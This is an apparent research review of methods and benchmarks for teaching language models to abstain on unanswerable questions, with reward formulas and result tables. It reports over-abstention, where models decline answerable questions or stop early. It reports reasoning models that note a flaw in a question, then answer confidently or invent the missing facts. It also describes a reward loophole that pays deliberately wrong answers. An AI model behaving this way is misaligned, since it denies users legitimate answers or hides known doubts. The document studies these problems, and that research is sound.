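Gao and colleagues report that TruthRL's rewards often led models to abstain on everything, but the version in this comparison was far from doing so. KARL gave more correct answers than TruthRL and also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, KARL scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct one, and TruthRL scores higher if the penalty is larger. On TriviaQA, the break-even ratio is about 2.8.

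KARL's definition of a solvable question may explain some of the extra errors. If the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly and makes eight attempts, there is a 57% chance that at least one is right. KARL then counts the question as solvable and penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer, even though the model would be wrong 90% of the time.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the reward for abstaining. It sets this reward to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is an estimate of accuracy given by the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. The reward is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. An attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, so abstaining is the better choice exactly when p̂ is below 50%. This is the same threshold as in TruthRL, but the model has a stronger incentive to abstain below it and to answer above it.

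Using this reward directly would also change the advantages of the other answers in the group, because changing one reward changes the group's average and standard deviation. TIAR therefore computes the advantages with TruthRL's rewards first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to those of the abstentions. For a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages are as follows.

| Method | Correct answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
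|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Abstention reward of 1 − 2p̂ | +1.54 | +1.15 | −0.77 |
| TIAR | +2.12 | +1.37 | −0.71 |

The direct method weakens the training signal from the one correct answer, which is the most important response for the model to learn from. In a test, its average accuracy was 0.76 points lower than TruthRL's.

Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions that all have answers, then tested on AbstentionBench, where many questions have none. TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on only 17 of 31 datasets, with almost the same average accuracy, and each result comes from a single training run. When the researchers multiplied the adjustment by 0.3, both F1 and accuracy fell sharply, though 0, 0.5 and 1 worked well. This erratic pattern suggests that chance differences between runs could be as large as TIAR's advantage.

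TIAR might also make the abstention trap worse. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, p̂ is zero, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 1.73 to 2.73. Training lasted only 20 steps, which may have been too short for a problem to appear.

### Rewards for naming what is missing

If nobody can answer a question, developers can label it unanswerable in advance and reward the model for abstaining, without estimating what the model knows. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) did this with questions that lack a necessary fact, contain a contradiction or ask about something unknown. One example asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. About 30% of the questions used in reinforcement learning were unanswerable.

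The model receives a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable question. It receives another 0.7 if it also explains what is missing and a second model judges that the explanation matches a reference. On an answerable question, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

Unlike TruthRL's rewards, these teach the model to detect invalid questions rather than to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. On an answerable question, an error isn't penalised and abstaining earns less than any answer, so even a hopeless guess is better than abstaining. This also means that the reward for abstaining can't trap the model into abstaining on answerable questions.

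Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on written examples, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows results on their test set, in percent. The last two rows show results with one part of the reward changed.

| Model | Abstention recall | Correct explanation | Over-abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
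| Fine-tuned on examples only | 51.9 | 37.0 | 17.3 | 55.4 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| No reward for explanations | 64.5 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| No penalty for wrongly abstaining | 82.4 | 63.8 | 36.2 | 46.1 |

Most of the gain in recall came from the written examples. Reinforcement learning added 16 points of recall but also raised over-abstention by 3 points. Rewarding explanations slightly improved both recall and the explanations. The penalty for wrongly abstaining mattered far more for keeping the model useful. When training included no unanswerable questions, recall was 4.4%, lower than the original model's.

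The skill partly transferred to other tests. On SelfAware, a separate set of unanswerable questions, recall rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. On another benchmark, it rose from 30.0% to only 40.1%.

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

A fixed penalty for wrong answers trains a model to have one level of caution, but a doctor and a quiz player may want different levels. Developers can instead write the required confidence τ into the prompt and make the reward depend on it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) uses a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − τ on average, so the model should answer when p exceeds τ.

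Group-based training can erase this signal. Suppose all eight responses in a group are answers, and three are correct. With τ at 0.6, the rewards are 0.4 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. With τ at 0.9, they are 0.1 and −0.9. After subtracting the group average, the advantages are +0.625 and −0.375 in both cases. The model can learn about τ only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

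In October 2026, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, then tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They compared it with a model that saw the same prompts but always trained with a reward based on 0.75. They also tried leaving the original model unchanged and releasing its answers only when a separate confidence score exceeded τ. One such score came from asking the original model whether its answer was true. The other came from a selector, a copy of the model trained to judge answers. All the questions had answers, and these are the averages on TriviaQA:

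| System | Score per question | Coverage | Error rate on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward fixed at 0.75 | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward follows τ | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Original model's confidence score | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

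Making the reward depend on τ seemed to help, but the results varied so much across three training runs that the true effect could be zero. It also did not make the model more responsive to the prompt. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points under the fixed reward. The selector clearly beat the original confidence score on TriviaQA. On a second set of questions, even the selector scored below zero, so abstaining every time would have scored higher.

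*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes similar problems in two earlier attempts. One trained model ignored the stated threshold, and another responded only weakly to the stated penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) then trained a single model to follow different user-stated targets for its accuracy on the questions it answers. Their method, RLEC, preserves the part of the learning signal that distinguishes one target from another and changes the rewards on a schedule to keep training stable.

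### Better abstention or better answers?

A model trained to abstain can lower its error rate by answering better, without abstaining better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects. For a model with coverage c, the error rate on its answers is

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions the model now answers. G_dis is the share of the model's abstentions that fall on questions the original model would have got wrong. At 50% coverage, a one-point gain in either G_ans or G_dis lowers the error rate by one point.

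TruthRL had nearly the same G_dis as a good confidence threshold on the original model. Its advantage came from G_ans, which averaged about 5 points across three models and three sets of answerable questions.

This suggests a simpler recipe, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. It first trains the model purely for accuracy, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. These rewards encourage guessing, just as rewards of 1 and 0 do. TAPS then adds a confidence threshold that withholds doubtful answers. The best overall confidence score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct. The table shows average error rates on answered questions, and the systems in each row have the same coverage.

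| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a method with changing rewards | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS was clearly better than R-Tuning and UCPO but only slightly better than TruthRL. It did better in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL. Its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, on which TAPS had a 5-point lower error rate on average. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points.

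A stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can change coverage by moving a threshold, without retraining. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, which should lower the confidence needed to answer from 75% to 50% to 25%. Yet coverage changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

Che and colleagues also move abstention out of training. In their version, the model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

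2 · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is smallest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The first term is necessary because, without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.79 for an honest attempt but 1 for giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. With it, the honest attempt earns 1.39.

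This reward raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%, with the kind of training mixture that had made the other model stop answering. The researchers read the confidence from the model's activations, so they haven't shown that a model can reliably state it in words.

The tests of TAPS and of this confidence reward included no questions that nobody can answer, so they don't show whether a confidence threshold could replace training like Abstain-R1's. A probe trained on right and wrong answers to valid questions may give high confidence to a fluent answer to an invalid one. Developers could add invalid questions to the probe's training data and label every direct answer to them as wrong.

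## How often language models abstain when they should

In tests published in 2025, ordinary chat models declined about two thirds of the questions they should have declined, and some models trained to reason step by step declined fewer than half. By late 2026, several leading models could decline nearly every unanswerable question in a test, but some also declined many answerable questions.

### What AbstentionBench found in 2025

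The broadest evidence comes from AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in June 2025. They tested 20 models on the benchmark's 20 datasets, which contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions alongside answerable ones. A small language model judged the responses, and recall is the share of questions labeled unanswerable on which the tested model abstained.

Recall ranged from nearly zero to nearly perfect, depending on the dataset. It was highest on a set of questions about topics such as future events and unsolved problems, and lowest on MediQ, a set of medical questions stripped of all information about the patient. False premises were also difficult. For Llama 3.1 8B, recall was 0.95 on questions about recent events but 0.53 on questions with a false premise. A small model called OLMo, asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, replied that Orwell began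 the novel in 1938 and finished it in 1939.

The table shows averages over all the datasets for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, made from Llama 3.3 70B (reasoning) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
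| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1, made from Qwen2.5 32B (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Model size made almost no difference to abstention recall. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only 0.02 higher.

Reasoning training lowered abstention recall in both models that Kirichenko and colleagues could compare with their original versions. Recall fell by 0.20 for one model and 0.28 for the other, which are relative drops of 30% and 39%, even though both models answered more questions correctly. The average drop of 24% that the researchers report is in percentage points.

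Other comparisons suggest that reasoning doesn't always do this much harm. Tülu 3's developers published a version of the models after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered recall by only 0.01 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.02 in the 8-billion-parameter one. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B abstained on 53.3% of unanswerable questions and the ordinary version on 52.8%. The loss therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model to reason.

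### Maths problems with missing facts

Three of AbstentionBench's datasets pair ordinary maths and science problems with copies that contain only the final question. One copy reads "How many bolts in total does it take?" The s1.1 model treated this as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

These items test whether a model notices that nearly everything is missing, which can be easy. Llama 3.1 8B had a recall of 0.91 on the school maths problems, but 0.70 on a multiple-choice maths set and 0.53 on a multiple-choice science set, perhaps because the options gave it something to choose from. The items don't test whether a model can find a single gap in an otherwise complete problem.

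A fourth dataset, Unanswerable Math Word Problems, contains gaps of that kind. In one problem, a man travels partly by train and partly by car. The journey takes 6.5 hours if he covers 400 km by train, and 7 hours if he covers 200 km by train. The problem asks for both speeds but omits the total distance. If T is the speed of the train and C the speed of the car, subtracting one journey time from the other gives

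200/C − 200/T = 0.5

Many pairs of speeds satisfy this equation, so the problem has no single answer. The s1.1 model gave 80 km/h for the train and 100 km/h for the car. Those speeds make the left side −0.5, so the answer contradicts even the facts the problem states.

### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

A reasoning model often writes that a question is flawed and then answers it anyway. One multiple-choice question in AbstentionBench is about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall, but it omits the ladder's length. In its reasoning, the model s1.1 repeatedly wrote that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths, none of which produced any of the four options, and gave one of the options as its final answer.

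Kirichenko and colleagues checked how common this is by giving the judge the model's reasoning as well as its answer. Recall rose because the reasoning contained doubts that the answers omitted. But precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages self-questioning. Doubt in the reasoning is a weak signal because it also appears when the model can answer the question.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) studied the same failure in five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using maths problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but four of the five abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable problems. In some failures, the model invented the missing fact and solved the problem.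 In others, it kept reasoning to the 10,000-token limit, often after recognising the flaw.

The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it abstained at one or more of these points. They also asked the models why the question was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation. This second test is weaker evidence because the prompt reveals that the question is unanswerable.

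Better evidence comes from the models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these activations to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of a model's reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most models. However, they trained and tested it on problems altered in the same ways, so it may partly detect the alterations.

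Liu and colleagues then monitored these activations as the model reasoned. When the activations indicated that the problem was unanswerable, the software intervened to make the model more likely to abstain. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Recall, unchanged | Recall, with monitoring | Accuracy on answerable problems, unchanged | Accuracy, with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
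| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Recall rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. The models therefore had information about answerability that they weren't using. Unlike in AbstentionBench, the larger model in each family had higher recall.

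### Models tested in 2026

Results for newer models vary greatly with the task. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models that plan actions for robots, using 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0%, and the worst, Qwen 3.5 27B, on 9.2%. A model designed for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, abstained on 16.5%. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. Within the GPT 5.4 family, size again made little difference, and more reasoning reduced abstention.

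*EarthRecord* (November 2026) reported much higher recall from models that use software tools to answer questions about satellite images. Every answer field accepted "insufficient evidence" as a reply. The table compares recall with how often the models gave that reply to two other kinds of question: those that require recognising something in an image and those a model can answer by calculation.

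| Model | Recall (36 runs) | Abstention on recognition questions | Abstention on calculation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 29.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92% | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

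Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol abstained on almost all unanswerable questions and rarely on answerable ones. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra abstained on every unanswerable question, but they also often abstained on recognition questions after only two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. They typically used five to ten calls when they did answer such questions, so much of their over-abstention may come from stopping too early.

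The 36 runs seem to consist of 12 questions asked three times each. With so few questions, a model with a perfect score could still miss up to about 22% of similar questions.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues used a stricter design. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers, each with the option "I abstain from answering". Each question had two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. A model that could detect that the correct answer was missing would abstain much more often on the second version. Across eight models, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. It rose by 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra, 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about 3 on average for the other six.

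The models differed much more when the correct answer was present. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained on those questions, the Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. The benchmark counts all of these as over-abstentions, although declining may be right when a model hasn't learned an obscure research finding.

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the correct option was available and 11.1 points more when it was removed, which gives a label-based recall of 74%. Wilcox and colleagues instead use Wen and colleagues' formula, which also counts wrong answers to valid questions as failures to abstain, and their published scores imply a recall of about 72%. The same scores imply that, when the correct option was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and a wrong one only 3% of the time. Since removing the correct option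 raised abstention by only 11 points, Astra seems to have switched to a wrong answer on roughly two thirds of the questions it had answered correctly.

### Guessing when the model doesn't know

AA-Omniscience measures abstention on factual questions that all have answers. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. One minus a model's hallucination rate on this test is an upper limit on the share of its would-be errors that it avoids by abstaining.

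The rates of leading models now differ widely. On Artificial Analysis' current page, Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort both have rates of 4%. In October 2026, the firm's article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 11% for Carbon at high effort and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Recall can therefore be at most 96% for Argon, 89% for Carbon at high effort, 50% for Opus 5.5 and 41% for Astra.

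A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, at 8%. A model with a high rate can still decline invalid questions, as Opus 5.5 did 35 of 36 times when *EarthRecord*'s images didn't contain enough evidence.

How often a model abstains can also depend on the test, so a single score is a poor guide to how often it will abstain elsewhere. On the Arctic questions with a correct option, ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 95% of those it didn't get right, compared with at most 41% for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience. The difference may come from the model version, the subject or the Arctic test's explicit option to abstain.

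### Models that search the web

A search tool can supply facts a model lacks, but it can't make an invalid question answerable. In January 2026, Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. They matched the two halves for length and topic. An unanswerable question might be "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state.

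According to the paper, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, a relative increase of 24.0%. It also reduced average abstention on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%, a relative decrease of 12.8%.

More than half of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search therefore did little harm to most of these models, though it didn't help them recognise unanswerable questions either.

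More searching made the problem worse for o4-mini. When the researchers let it search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving at about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling. For unanswerable questions, Xie and colleagues also sorted the retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that none existed. Models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, probably because people rarely write down that something is unknown.

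Some of that contrast may come from the questions themselves, since an obviously unanswerable question is more likely to have a document explaining why it can't be answered. To test whether such documents help, the researchers added ten artificial ones per question to the collection the models searched. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that the added documents may have ranked too low in the search results or been outnumbered by others.

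Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect how often a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, but about as often as before, or slightly more, after a series of unanswerable ones.

### Prompts that encourage abstention

The simplest way to raise recall without retraining is to change the model's instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to question the user when a request was unclear or assumed something false. This raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision.

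Xie and colleagues measured how encouraging abstention affected the accuracy of six models with search. Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised abstention to 63.4% and lowered accuracy to 69.6%. When the models were instead made to assess first whether a question was answerable, abstention was 61.5% and accuracy was 69.9%.

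Abstention prompts can sharply reduce performance on valid inputs. Hasanov and colleagues tested an image model that declined nearly everything when given such a prompt. They also tried a prompt on Qwen3.5-2B, a small 2026 language model, using parts of AbstentionBench. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 83.3% to 90.9%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 48.3% to 36.0%.

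### Steering a model's activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal activations while it processes a question. Itai and colleagues calculated which way to push them from 64 pairs of nearly identical questions, one calling for abstention and one answerable. At a given layer of the model, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted the answerable average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. If x is the model's activation and r is this direction, the steered activation is

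x′ = x + m · r

A positive m encourages abstention, and a negative m discourages it.

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, was tested in November 2026 on two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Without steering, the larger model invented a date when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With steering, it asked which bill the user meant. Adding the direction in the middle layers raised abstention recall on ambiguous questions and on questions about fictional people and works. But it also made the models abstain more often on answerable questions, so part of the effect was a general reluctance to answer. At the highest steering strength, more than 10% of responses broke down, for example by repeating the same token.

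Steering can have side effects because different kinds of abstention partly share a direction. Subtracting the direction for refusing harmful requests also made the model more willing to answer questions about things that don't exist. Before the subtraction, the model said it couldn't recall a fictional character. Afterward, it named an invented actress as the performer of the role.

Hasanov and colleagues tried to limit over-abstention with a more selective method, called Dr. No. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team identified the three features most active when the model correctly abstained and the three most active when it correctly answered. Dr. No strengthens the abstention features and weakens the answering features, and it makes larger changes on inputs where the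 abstention features are already active.

The table gives results in percent for Dr. No and other methods. The maths results are averages for Qwen3.5-2B over AbstentionBench datasets. The image results are for LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B on UNK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures.

| Method | Maths: recall | Maths: accuracy on answerable | Images: recall | Images: accuracy on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
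| Unchanged model | 71.0 | 71.3 | 33.2 | 37.5 |
| Abstention prompt | 82.4 | 67.5 | 93.8 | 6.1 |
| Softmax confidence threshold | 84.9 | 68.9 | 42.4 | 32.1 |
| Dr. No | 88.2 | 69.2 | 50.3 | 31.5 |
| Dr. No with abstention prompt | 93.2 | 50.7 | 95.8 | 4.0 |

On maths, Dr. No raised recall by 17 points and lowered accuracy by only 2. But a plain confidence threshold did almost as well, and combining Dr. No with a prompt discarded many correct answers. The accuracy figures also understate over-abstention, because accuracy doesn't fall when the model declines a valid question it would have got wrong. On MuSiQue, Dr. No had a worse trade-off than a simple baseline.

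How well steering works depends on what makes the question unanswerable. Hasanov and colleagues also report paired scores for MM-UPD, another set of image questions. When the question didn't fit the image, Dr. No raised the paired score from 53.4% to 57.6%, compared with 54.9% for the best confidence threshold. When the options didn't fit the question, Dr. No scored 45.5%, compared with 49.4% for the best threshold. When only the correct option was missing, it scored 30.2%, compared with 41.3%. Here the image and question are both normal, so the model has to work out the answer and then notice that it isn't among the options.
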